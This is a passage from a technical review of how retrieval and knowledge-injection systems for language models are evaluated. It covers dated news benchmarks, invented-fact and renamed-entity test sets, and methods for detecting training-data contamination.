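| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, earlier in some subjects | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

A tester relying on OpenAI's date could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol on news from March 2026, some of which it already knew. A model can also know some facts from after its measured boundary. When asked for companies' quarterly earnings per share, Sol was right or nearly right for 87% of the results published before its decline began and for 31% of those published after its boundary. The boundary also differs by subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for market movements and August 2026 for economic news and policy.

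An open-weight model's release date is a safe limit, because the downloaded weights do not change. Commercial models are harder to date, since a company can update a model and keep its name. Li, Wan and colleagues therefore record the days they ran each one. Even a 90-day margin may be too short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and disclosed that some of its training data was as recent as 6 August.

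### What a test of recent facts leaves out

Events from the last few months are a small and unusual sample of what people ask about. They include little history, medicine or geography, and OKBench covers only online news in English. Results for search methods may not carry over to other kinds of questions either. On OKBench, BM25, which matches words, found the right article more often than two vector search methods, although vector search often does better on standard tests. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that news questions favour word matching because they contain many distinctive names.

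When closed-book accuracy is close to zero, the gain is approximately *b*. A developer whose users ask mostly about familiar subjects still has to use older facts to measure *a*, the share of known answers that the model still gets right with retrieval.

A model also has little basis for doubting a wrong document about events after its cutoff. Lai and Huang gave models passages with false answers and told them to give the answer they believed was correct. GPT-5.1 repeated the false answer for 42.7% of questions about events before its cutoff and 92.0% of those about later events. A model that scores well with documents on a test of newer facts may therefore only be copying what it is given.

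### How a dated test expires

A test built from recent events works only for models that finished training before those events. Lai and Huang tested models on two sets of questions from the same source. Without documents, the five models that took both sets correctly answered between 41% and 78% of the questions about January 2020 to April 2024, a period their training text covered. No model correctly answered more than 10.0% of the questions about November 2024 to April 2026. Scores without documents on this later set should rise as new models train on text from that period.

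LiveBrowseComp may already be out of date for the newest models. Its annotators worked from events that include the release of a short film on 2 March 2026, and Li, Wan and colleagues measured boundaries in June 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 5.5. These models may not have retained the facts, because the events are obscure, but a low score from an older model is no longer evidence that a newer one doesn't know them.

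A system like OKBench makes it easy to create a new test, but scores on different tests are hard to compare because the questions differ in difficulty as well as date. Lai and Huang recommend running every new model on both the old questions and a fresh set and reporting the results separately. The old set shows how scores change between models on identical questions, and the fresh set shows how models handle facts they could not have read. Lai and Huang also recommend repeating the closed-book test for each model, since an event's date does not establish whether a particular model knows about it.

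## Can a test be built from invented facts?

No existing model can have read a fact that a researcher makes up today, so a test of invented facts works for any of them, whatever its training cutoff. Once the test may have entered training data, its makers can generate a new version. Some researchers have built these tests by inventing a whole world and writing a knowledge base about it. Others have taken an existing question, kept the steps that lead to its answer, and replaced the people, places and things it mentions.

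### A knowledge base of imaginary products

Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024) used invented facts to test KBLaM, a new form of knowledge injection. KBLaM changes attention, the step in which each layer of a language model compares the current token with earlier tokens and draws information from those that match. Each token has a key vector, which determines how well it matches, and a value vector, which holds the information it passes on. KBLaM lets the model draw on the triples of a knowledge base as well as on earlier tokens.

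One of its triples describes something called Posh Poodle as a line of organic teas. A separate network turns "the description of Posh Poodle" into one vector and the text about tea into another. Small trained layers then convert the two vectors into a key and a value that Llama 3 8B can use. The output for token *n* is a weighted average of the values of the *M* triples and of the tokens read so far:

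$$\tilde{y}_n = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{w}_{n,m}}\,\tilde{v}_m + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{w_{n,i}}\,v_i}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{w}_{n,m}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{w_{n,i}}}$$

Here $\tilde{v}_m$ is the value of triple *m*, and $\tilde{w}_{n,m}$ measures how well its key matches the token. The symbols without a tilde are the same quantities for the prompt's tokens. The model doesn't compare triples with each other, so its memory use grows only in proportion to their number, and an engineer can correct a fact by replacing one pair of vectors. In a large knowledge base the triples would outweigh the question, so Wang and colleagues multiply the triples' weights by 100/*M* when the model is in use.

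Training leaves Llama's own weights unchanged and adjusts only the added layers. These layers have to learn how to read a knowledge base, not the facts in it, so the researchers could train them entirely on invented facts. GPT-4 made up 50 names for every pairing of 30 kinds of object, such as a restaurant or an app, with 30 themes, such as birds or Greek letters. For each of the 45,000 names it wrote a description, an objective and a purpose, which made about 135,000 triples. The researchers instructed it to give these texts little connection with the name, so that a model could not guess them. They trained on 120,000 triples and kept 15,000 for testing.

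Wang and colleagues compared KBLaM with unmodified Llama, which they tested both closed-book and with every triple written into its prompt. They report that Llama gave no sensible answers closed-book, while KBLaM came close to Llama with the triples in its prompt. Llama ran out of GPU memory when the prompt held more than 200 triples, but KBLaM could use more than 10,000 with little loss in performance. Because the facts were invented, Llama's prior knowledge couldn't have explained a lack of improvement from KBLaM. If KBLaM had failed while Llama succeeded with the triples in its prompt, the method would have been at fault.

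Among the ten examples of invented facts that Wang and colleagues print, a reader might well guess from the names that ThornTactician is a strategy game and Nova Citadel is a secure data centre. Two other examples use real names. The Mamas and the Papas were a pop group, but in the knowledge base their objective is to support parents. "The Doom That Came to Sarnath" is a story by H. P. Lovecraft, but in the knowledge base it is a fashion competition. A question about either one tests whether the model answers from the knowledge base rather than from its memory.

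The scoring also hides some failures. For simple questions, the researchers measured how similar an answer's words were to those of the reference, so a model that wrongly describes Posh Poodle as a dog salon would still get credit for the shared words. Wang and colleagues note that a single vector can lose exact names and numbers. This matters less for questions about descriptions and purposes than for a question about where Dante was born, which needs an exact name.

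#### From invented facts to real ones

Wang and colleagues ran a second test on triples from the emails of the energy company Enron. KBLaM did worse there than on the invented facts, though still better than closed-book Llama. This test shows how well the method carries over to real text, but its facts are not new to the model in the way invented facts are. They include public knowledge, such as that Allen & Overy is a partnership of solicitors, and the Pile contains the Enron emails.

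Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *AtlasKV*, kept KBLaM's method but trained it on real facts. They objected that KBLaM's training questions cover only descriptions, objectives and purposes. They took 20,000 of the roughly 1.5 billion triples in the ATLAS-Wiki graph and had a language model rewrite each relation as a noun, such as "cause", "rank" or "publication". This produced about one new kind of question for every thirteen triples. They also sorted the keys into a three-level hierarchy, so that the model compares a token with a few groups of keys before it searches within them. AtlasKV needs less than 20 GB of GPU memory for a billion triples, while KBLaM needs more than 40 GB for 100,000.

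The name and sample facts of ATLAS-Wiki suggest that it was built from Wikipedia, though Huang and colleagues don't say which texts the ATLAS graphs come from. One sample fact is that "Ramble On" is fifth on a list of the forty greatest Led Zeppelin songs. The two graphs they used for testing, ATLAS-Pes2o and ATLAS-CC, appear to come from research papers and the Common Crawl web archive. Language models commonly train on all three kinds of text, so the tests very probably have source contamination.

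A closed-book score would show how much this matters. Huang and colleagues list a closed-book baseline, but their tables give no score for it. The closest substitute is a test on questions whose answers appeared only in the larger of two graphs, which had 10,000 triples. With the smaller graph, the model scored 10.8 out of 100 on ATLAS-CC and 13.6 on ATLAS-Pes2o. With the larger one, it scored 46.4 and 50.7. The model therefore seems to have recalled few of these answers, perhaps because many of the questions are vague (one sample asks for the cause of "World records").

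The main measure is how often the correct triple received the most attention. It depends less on prior knowledge, because remembering an answer helps a model little in picking out one key among thousands. With 10,000 triples, AtlasKV ranked the correct one first for 40.0% of the ATLAS-CC questions, and KBLaM did so for 3.6%. On the Enron facts, AtlasKV scored 21.8% and KBLaM at most 9.1%. With a stronger network to encode the triples, KBLaM reached 20.7% on Enron and AtlasKV reached 19.0%, or 36.2% when it searched all the keys.

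KBLaM's success on its own invented facts was therefore a poor guide to how it would do on varied real ones. A test built from invented facts has to be varied as well as new, but KBLaM's held-out triples came from the same prompts as its training triples and covered the same three properties, so they could not reveal this weakness.

Huang and colleagues also trained a version on triples with randomly paired keys and values, a control much like the random-fact one used on earlier systems. The training error was almost the same for correct and random pairs up to a certain point, after which it dropped sharply for the correct pairs only. This is good evidence that the added layers learned to look facts up instead of memorising the training answers.

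### Invented worlds written as documents

A retrieval system needs documents to search, and the documents have to agree with one another. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates a fictional community and a small encyclopedia about it. The program first creates family trees and a network of friends, then gives each person a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies. Templates turn these facts into articles of about 160 tokens, with sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer." The researchers also tried having Llama 3.3 70B write the articles, but it introduced factual errors.

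The questions follow grammar rules that can nest one relation inside another. A simple question asks for David's friend, and a harder one asks for the nephew of a friend of someone who likes birdwatching. The articles mention only immediate relatives, so finding a nephew takes two steps and finding a second cousin takes five. Prolog, a logic programming language, derives every correct answer from the stored facts.

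This lets a researcher make the reasoning harder by adding steps to the questions and, separately, make the search harder by adding people. Gong and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B with the whole encyclopedia in its prompt, with the four best-matching articles, and as an agent that could search for itself. Its score fell in all three cases as the number of steps and the number of people grew. The program can generate 100,000 people in under six minutes and a million, half the number with Wikipedia biographies, in about four hours.

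People can also write the documents. For *RepLiQA* (2024), annotators wrote questions about documents that describe imaginary events. Each question had to include details that tie it to its own document, and each answer had to come from that document and not from outside knowledge. Human writing is more natural than text generated from a template, but once later models have trained on a published set, people have to write another, which is slow.

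#### Offices, leases and staff reviews

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) applies the same idea to company records. Its method, RIKER, first fills a database with invented people, properties and contracts, then uses templates to turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations in varied styles. The documents draw on a shared pool of names, so the agent who closes a lease also signs the report on it and appears in a staff evaluation. If the documents were generated independently, they would contradict each other and there would be no relations between them to ask about.

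The database can also be used to write questions about things that don't exist, such as the rent paid by a tenant whose name appears in no document. The right response is "Unknown", and any specific answer must be made up. In a test with documents totalling 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1 correctly answered 95.1% of the questions about facts in the documents, and GLM-4.5 answered 96.7%. But DeepSeek V3.1 invented an answer to 17.3% of the questions about missing facts, compared with 2.1% for GLM-4.5, a difference that an ordinary accuracy score would not show.

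Declining to answer questions about missing facts is a good sign only if the model can also find the facts that are present. In a smaller test of 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.2 1B declined to answer 54.5% of the questions about missing facts, more than the much larger Llama 4 Scout. But Llama 3.2 1B correctly answered only 4.5% of the questions that needed a fact from a single document.

Successive tests made from the news differ in difficulty. To check whether versions of RIKER also differ in difficulty, Roig generated four sets of documents with the same settings but entirely different contents.

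| Percent correct on four independently generated sets | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 78.9 | 81.4 |
| Granite 4 Small | 33.8 | 39.9 |

Because these differences are so small, a developer can replace the test for each new model and still compare the scores, at least among strong models. This is an advantage over dated questions.

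Roig notes that a system that cannot find facts in simple synthetic documents will fail on real ones, but that passing the synthetic test does not guarantee success elsewhere. Real leases contain mistakes, amendments and references to other documents, and real encyclopedia articles mention a birthplace among hundreds of other facts. Like a test of recent events, a test built from invented facts can't measure *a*, the share of known answers that stay correct after retrieval.

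### Real questions with new names

Replacing the names in existing questions keeps the sentences and reasoning of a real test. In their study of renamed HotpotQA questions, Liu and colleagues used a method they call SeedRG, which has five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, extracts a graph from the question and its documents. The nodes are people, places and things, and the links are the relations between them.
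2. For each node, the model proposes a replacement of the same type that other models are unlikely to know. A composer becomes another composer, and a city another city.
3. The method makes the same replacements in the question, the answer and the documents.
4. It extracts the graph again and discards the item if the structure has changed.
5. It asks a model the new question three times without documents. If any reply contains the right answer, it discards the names and tries others.

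One original question asks for the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band, who is Italian-Scottish. In the new version, the band is Mellow Vibes Harmony and the answer is Galician-Welsh. Without documents, a model answered the original question correctly but replied "Unknown" to the new one.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 74 questions from HotpotQA and 70 from WikiHop, both of which require combining documents, and to 100 from QASC, a multiple-choice science test. They then tested three models that had not written the questions.

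| Percent correct without documents | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, renamed | WikiHop, original | WikiHop, renamed | QASC, original | QASC, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 62.9 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 12.9 | 82.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1 | 4.1 | 40.0 | 5.7 | 77.0 | 16.0 |

Renaming removed most of what the models could answer from memory. The abstract reports a reduction of at least 78%, which is true for GPT-5 and Gemini, but Claude's score fell by only 71% on HotpotQA and 67% on WikiHop. The remaining score on QASC probably comes from guessing, since its questions have eight options and random guessing would score 12.5%.

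#### Why not have a model write new questions?

A simpler method is to show a language model an old question and ask for a similar one about different things. Liu and colleagues also tried this, with a prompt requiring questions that nobody could answer without the documents. Without documents, GPT-5 still answered 19% of the new HotpotQA-style questions, 39% of the WikiHop-style ones and 32% of the QASC-style ones. One of the new questions was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, who is a famous Mexican film-maker.

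More often, the new questions contradicted what GPT-5 knew. For one of them, the writing model invented a band called The Echoes with a lead guitarist called Alex Chen. There is a real band with that name, and without documents the tested model gave the name of its guitarist, Vic Briggs. Across the three tests, the tested model confidently gave answers that conflicted with the invented text on 53% to 70% of the new questions. Liu and colleagues found no such conflicts with renamed questions. Language models tend to reuse familiar names when they invent things, so telling them to be original is not enough to prevent these conflicts.

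### Do the rankings of retrieval systems change?

Liu and colleagues argue that what a model remembers hides the differences between retrieval systems. They compared HippoRAG, GraphRAG and OG-RAG, which organise documents as graphs, with ordinary vector search. GPT-5 scored almost the same with all four on the original HotpotQA questions, but on the renamed ones it scored 47.3% with HippoRAG, 44.6% with vector search, 36.5% with GraphRAG and 29.7% with OG-RAG.

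The gap is wider in only some of their results. The next table shows the difference in points between the best and worst of the four systems.

| Gap between best and worst system | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, renamed | WikiHop, original | WikiHop, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 18.6 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

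On HotpotQA the gap grew for every model, though only slightly for Claude. On WikiHop it shrank for every model, although the paper presents both tests as cases where renaming revealed differences. On QASC the gap grew from 3 to 7 points for GPT-5 and from 1 to 5 for Claude. Each test had 70 to 100 questions, so several of these changes could be due to chance.

Renaming changed the order of the systems less than the size of the gaps between them. HippoRAG beat GraphRAG and OG-RAG with every model on the original HotpotQA and WikiHop questions. It also beat them on the renamed questions, except that with Claude it tied with GraphRAG once and lost to OG-RAG once. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that HippoRAG beats both systems with every model on the renamed questions, and that the original tests do not show this. A developer would mostly have chosen the same system from the original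 questions, though with less confidence on HotpotQA.

Vector search came within about three points of HippoRAG in most of the renamed tests and beat it in a few. That comparison may matter more in practice, because the graph systems take extra work to set up. The best and worst systems stayed the same when the researchers regenerated the WikiHop questions four times, so the result does not depend on one set of names.

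### What else does renaming change?

Liu and colleagues judge a test by two measures. Closed-book accuracy should be low, and the difference between gold-context and closed-book accuracy should be high, because it shows how much retrieval could add. The sum of the two measures is gold-context accuracy, which roughly halved for GPT-5 on HotpotQA after renaming.

| Percent correct with the right documents | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, renamed | WikiHop, original | WikiHop, renamed | QASC, original | QASC, renamed |
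|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8 | 43.2 | 82.9 | 57.1 | 93.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2 | 73.0 | 92.9 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.1 | 51.4 | 81.4 | 57.1 | 98.0 | 92.0 |

Scores fell in all nine comparisons. Some fall is to be expected, because a model can also use its memory when it has the documents, and renaming takes that help away. The formula for the gain from a knowledge base shows whether this is enough to explain the fall. On the original HotpotQA questions, GPT-5 knew half the answers. Even if it kept all of them when it received the documents (*a* = 1), it must have answered this share of the others:

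$$b \geq \frac{0.838 - 0.500}{1 - 0.500} \approx 0.68$$

On the renamed HotpotQA questions, where GPT-5 knew almost nothing, *b* was between 0.42 and 0.44. So GPT-5 used the right documents successfully for about 43% of the unfamiliar questions in the renamed test, compared with at least 68% in the original. The 68% figure covers only 37 questions, but the difference is large, so renaming made the questions harder in some way besides removing GPT-5's memory of the facts. On WikiHop and QASC, the same calculation shows no clear fall in *b* for GPT-5, so the loss of memory could account for the lower scores there.

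Liu and colleagues conclude that their method preserves difficulty, because the graphs of the old and new questions differ by less than 5% in the number of nodes and links. As further evidence, they rewrote the documents from the graph with the links rearranged, and scores dropped. This shows that structure affects difficulty, but not that questions with the same structure are equally hard, and the scores with the right documents suggest that they are not.

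#### Broken items and odd text

Some of the renamed questions may be flawed. A program that changes "Florence" throughout an article also has to change "Florentine", "the city on the Arno" and every other phrase for the same place. If it misses one, the text no longer supports the new answer, or supports two answers. The graph check could miss such an error, because the same model that made the replacements also draws the graph.

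Broken questions can't be the whole explanation. Claude correctly answered 73.0% of the renamed HotpotQA questions when given the right documents, so about that share must be answerable, yet GPT-5 answered only 43.2%. GPT-5 may have been more reluctant to accept statements about bands and singers it had never heard of, but this is a guess, because Liu and colleagues don't break down its errors. Reading the questions that Claude got right and GPT-5 got wrong would be a quick way to check.

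Renamed text can also remain recognisable. If an article replaces Dante and Florence with invented names but keeps the poem about a journey through hell, a model may still associate the text with Dante. It may then answer from memory with the original names, which are now wrong, and score lower. Closed-book questions rarely reveal this problem because they don't include the article. It would appear only in the scores with documents, where it looks like poor reading.

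These side effects change how much a knowledge base appears to add. Perfect retrieval could have added 33.8 points to GPT-5's score on the original HotpotQA questions and 41.8 on the renamed ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the possible gain fell slightly, from 50.0 to 47.3 points. Renaming cut its closed-book score from 31.1% to 4.1%, but lowered its score with the documents by even more. A developer who measured only the gain would conclude that renaming had not improved the test.

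### Keeping the names and changing the facts

A third variant keeps the names but changes the facts about them in the documents, as Longpre and colleagues did when they swapped the answers in passages. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this variant to repair existing tests. A model first checks each question for signs of memorization. A reasoning model then finds the passage that contains the evidence, and a rewriting step changes that passage to support a different answer.

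#### How the check works

Fang and colleagues look for three signs that a model relies on memory: it answers correctly without the documents, it fails when they reword the question, and it gives the original answer after they reverse the question's meaning. Without documents, GPT-4o gave exactly the right answer to 41% of HotpotQA questions and 27% of questions from MuSiQue, a test designed to require several documents. Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer to 40% of the reversed HotpotQA questions.

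Based on these signs, the researchers rewrote 71% of the HotpotQA items and 61% of the MuSiQue items. These percentages probably overstate how much the models remembered, because their described procedure treats any wrong answer to a reworded question as a sign of memory, even though a model can also get a question wrong when it is hard.

#### What the rewritten tests measure

Most models scored lower on the rewritten tests. The researchers also tried a simpler version, in which a model picked any alternative answer and changed the passage to match.

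| Percent of exact matches on HotpotQA, with documents | Original | Random new answer | LastingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71 | 50 | 42 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 47 | 41 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 43 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 42 | 48 |

A random new answer already makes the remembered one useless, and it accounts for most of the fall. LastingBench goes further. It generates several rewrites and tries to select the one that contradicts the model's knowledge most strongly. To do this it calculates

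$$\text{score} = \text{PPL}(q) - \text{PPL}(q \mid c)$$

where PPL is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, *q* is the question and *c* is the rewritten passage. The formula in fact favours passages that make the question less surprising, which is not clearly the same as contradicting what the model knows.

Fang and colleagues see the additional fall as a sign that their version resists cheating better. But both versions had already changed the answer, so the fall more likely comes from conflict between the passage and the model's memory. One of their rewritten passages replaces Dubai with Mars, and a reader who doubts it isn't cheating. A test full of such passages measures how readily a model accepts implausible claims, which varies widely among current models.

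They also argue that future models will be less likely to memorise the rewritten tests. When they trained four models on both versions of one test, the training error stayed higher on the rewritten version. Higher error is expected with surprising text, and it doesn't show what the models would remember afterwards.

#### When one changed fact contradicts another

Changing a single fact can also make a collection of documents contradict itself. Gong and colleagues give the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025. Beethoven may have met Mozart in 1787, so a consistent collection would also need a new biography of Beethoven and new versions of every article that places either man in the wrong century. A test can avoid this problem by supplying only the altered passage. If the test searches all of Wikipedia, the search may return an unaltered article with the old date, which the model has good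 reason to prefer.

An invented world avoids these contradictions because its makers decide all the facts before they write any text. Renaming avoids most of them if the new names don't already exist and the method replaces the old names everywhere. Changing facts about real people and places is the most likely of the three approaches to cause contradictions, but it is the only one that tests whether a model will update something it has already learned.

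## How can one check that a fact was absent from training?

A fact that no encyclopedia would repeat can still be in a model's training data. KBLaM's developers tested a knowledge base on real data using Enron's internal emails, most of which are routine office messages. But Gao and colleagues put those emails in the Pile as an example of how people write to each other. The emails take up 0.88 GiB, roughly half a million messages, and a full run through the Pile as published trains a model on each one twice.

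An obscure fact may still appear in the training text, and a model may not retain every fact that appears there. Wei and colleagues found that a model may memorise one detail of a biography and miss another from the same page. Researchers therefore need to know both whether any training document stated the fact and whether the model can still produce it. A test of retrieval needs only facts that the model can't recall, because retrieval can help with a forgotten fact as much as with a new one. A test of knowledge injection should use facts that never appeared in training, because further training may only strengthen a trace the model already has.

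### Searching the training text

Researchers can search a training corpus if its developers have published it. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, describe tools that count and search text in ten open corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes, including C4 and the Pile. *Infini-gram mini* covers 46 terabytes and usually finds a string within seconds. Outsiders cannot search the training text of GPT-5 or Claude. A match in a public web crawl suggests that such a model probably trained on the page, but finding no match is only weak evidence that the text was absent.

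Most of these tools look for exact wording. *Infini-gram mini* checks a test for contamination by cutting each question or passage into overlapping 50-character pieces, and counts an item as "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces occur in the corpus. Of the SQuAD passages it checked, 2.8% are dirty in the Pile and 40.1% are dirty in DCLM-baseline, a larger collection of web pages. But SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and the Pile includes the English Wikipedia, so the Pile must contain far more than 2.8% of the facts in them. Editors had probably reworded many of the passages by the time EleutherAI collected its copy, and differences in formatting also break exact matches.

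*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a model's answer and finds long word-for-word matches in the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the training pages that contain the same words. A match proves that the words were in the training text, but the researchers warn that it doesn't show that the page caused the answer or that the claim is true. The lack of a match doesn't show that the fact was absent, because the training text may state it in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when researchers renamed the variables in a piece of code, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the code's true source first, except for very short snippets.

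For facts, it is better to search for documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence, as Kandpal and colleagues did when they counted mentions. Many of the matching documents won't state the fact, but if there are none, the fact is probably absent. The search should include other forms of the names, such as "Firenze", but even then it will miss facts that a model could work out by combining documents. Elazar's tools support such combined queries, while the compressed index behind *Infini-gram mini* handles them poorly.

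### Testing whether a model trained on a document

When a developer keeps the training text private, researchers can try to infer from a model's output whether it trained on a particular document, which is called membership inference. Most methods use the probabilities the model gives to the document's words, because training on a document raises them. But some documents are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. Many studies also compare documents from before and after a training cutoff, which can differ in topic and style, so a method may seem to work by detecting those differences.

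Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided these problems with a controlled experiment. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Beforehand, they prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and replaced some of the training text with one document from each pair, chosen at random. For comparison, they used the Allen Institute's own version of the model, which had trained on the same text in the same order without the inserted documents.

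The main results cover 4,832 pairs of research papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The researchers removed any document that shared a run of 40 words with the earlier training text, then inserted one document from each pair only once. In 85.4% of the pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner, so inserting a document once has a measurable effect, but the effect is usually too weak to identify a single document. The table shows how many inserted documents each test detected when it was set to wrongly flag 1% of the documents left out.

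| Test | Inserted documents detected |
|---|---|
| Tests that use only the model itself | At most 1.6% |
| Comparison with the otherwise identical model | 3.8% |
| Comparison, adjusted for random variation within each document | 8.8% |
| Adjusted comparison, with a separate threshold for each kind of document | 31.4% |

Outsiders almost never have an otherwise identical model to compare with, so for a commercial model the first row is the most realistic.

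A negative result from such a test is very weak evidence of absence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a certain document, and the 3.8% test finds nothing. The probability is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times (1 - 0.038)}{0.5 \times (1 - 0.038) + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.01)} \approx 0.493$$

so the test has lowered it by less than one point. Repetition makes documents easier to detect. For research papers, detection rose from 6% after one insertion to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each. At 79%, a negative result would lower the probability from 50% to about 18%.

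Positive results can also be wrong. If half of the tested documents were in the training text, 79% of the documents that the 3.8% test flags would be correctly identified. If only 0.2% were in the training text, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

Tests on groups of documents are much more reliable. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues could detect training on the group 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. The matching is essential because training on some research papers also made other research papers more probable. When they compared 13 papers that the model had not trained on with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly flagged the papers in more than 99.9% of trials.

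Even a perfect membership test would only answer the question for one document, and the same fact is often in others.

#### Tests for memorised questions

Other methods check whether a model has trained on the test itself. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the order of the questions. A model that has never trained on a test should not consistently give the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones, so a clearly higher probability is evidence of contamination. The method needs only the model's probabilities for the text.

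*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that also works for models that return only text. The researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asked the model to guess its exact wording, which is hard without having memorised the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much less often on questions the researchers had newly generated from textbooks than on three older tests.

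Both methods detect item contamination but not source contamination. The models may well have trained on the textbooks that the new questions are based on, or on other books that teach the same material.

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that developers who control the training data add some test questions to it at known rates, measure how much these additions raise the score, and use the result to correct for accidental contamination. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on PopQA questions that had appeared in the training text just once.

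### Asking the model

Closed-book screening, in which researchers drop the questions a model answers from memory, works for any model. It directly measures whether the model can answer without retrieval, which is what matters for a test of retrieval. But it can drop questions about facts that were absent from training and keep questions about facts that were present.

A screen can miss facts that a model recalls only some of the time. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each try, the chance that it fails all *n* tries is

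$$(1-p)^n$$

| Chance of a correct answer on each try | Missed by 1 try | Missed by 3 tries | Missed by 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

A screen of three tries, like the one in SeedRG, therefore misses about a third of the facts that a model recalls 30% of the time. The formula assumes independent tries. Repeating the same prompt with the model's randomness switched off usually gives the same answer, so extra tries add nothing.

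Varying the question helps, because a model may recall a fact when asked one way but not another. Wei and colleagues added chats between invented users to a model's training text. The model did little better than chance when given a username and asked to pick the matching personality from ten, but it was right up to 34% of the time when given the personality and asked for the username. They conclude that any test of memorisation gives only a lower bound on how much a model has memorised.

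Lucky guesses cause the opposite error, in which the screen discards facts the model doesn't know. With four answer options, a model that guesses afresh each time has a 58% chance of being right at least once in three tries, so the screen would discard more than half of these facts. Questions without options reduce the problem, but a model can still guess a person's birthplace from their name. The screen then removes people born where their names suggest and keeps the exceptions, so the remaining questions no longer represent the original set.

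#### Choosing questions that a model failed

Even when a screen works as intended, it selects questions that are biased against the model used for screening. Suppose a model recalls each of 1,000 facts 30% of the time, and the screen removes every fact it recalls at least once in three tries. About 343 facts will remain, and on a fresh attempt the model will answer about 103 of them correctly, so its closed-book accuracy on these supposedly unknown facts is still 30%. A researcher who reuses the screening answers as the closed-book result will report 0% and credit the knowledge base with 30 percentage points that the model would have scored without it.

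The bias also affects comparisons between models. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied tests that keep a question only if few models in a panel answer it correctly. A model's own vote decides the outcome only when the other votes are evenly balanced. The question is then kept if the model fails it and dropped if the model gets it right, so being on the panel can never raise the model's score. In panels of eight models, membership lowered a model's score by 4.1 points on a programming test and 6.5 points on MMLU. With 96 models, the drop on the programming test was only 0.4 points.

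The penalty partly carries over to other prompts. Panel members still lost 1.2 points when they answered the same programming tasks in a prompt format not used in the selection. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering a test against one model could especially hurt models built from the same pre-trained base, and could change the ranking of the others.

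A model outside the panel may know the answers, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did in the SeedRG study, so researchers have to repeat the screening for every model they test.

### Soft contamination

A model may also have trained on material that amounts to a test question in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call this soft contamination in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They count a training text as a "semantic duplicate" of a test question if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. The duplicate might be a Python function that does the same job with different names and a different method, or a more general problem that includes the test problem.

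Researchers looked for duplicates of test questions in the training data of Olmo 3. They searched 1% of its pre-training text and all of its fine-tuning data, about 260 GB in total. They converted the texts and the test questions into vectors, found the closest matches, and had a language model judge samples of them. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, the judge missed up to 30% of one kind of duplicate and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

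They found semantic duplicates for all the problems in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of those in a set from the programming competition site Codeforces. Standard filters would have removed few of these duplicates. The most effective single filter caught 6.5% of the duplicate pairs for Codeforces. All the filters together caught 10.9% of the pairs for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP.

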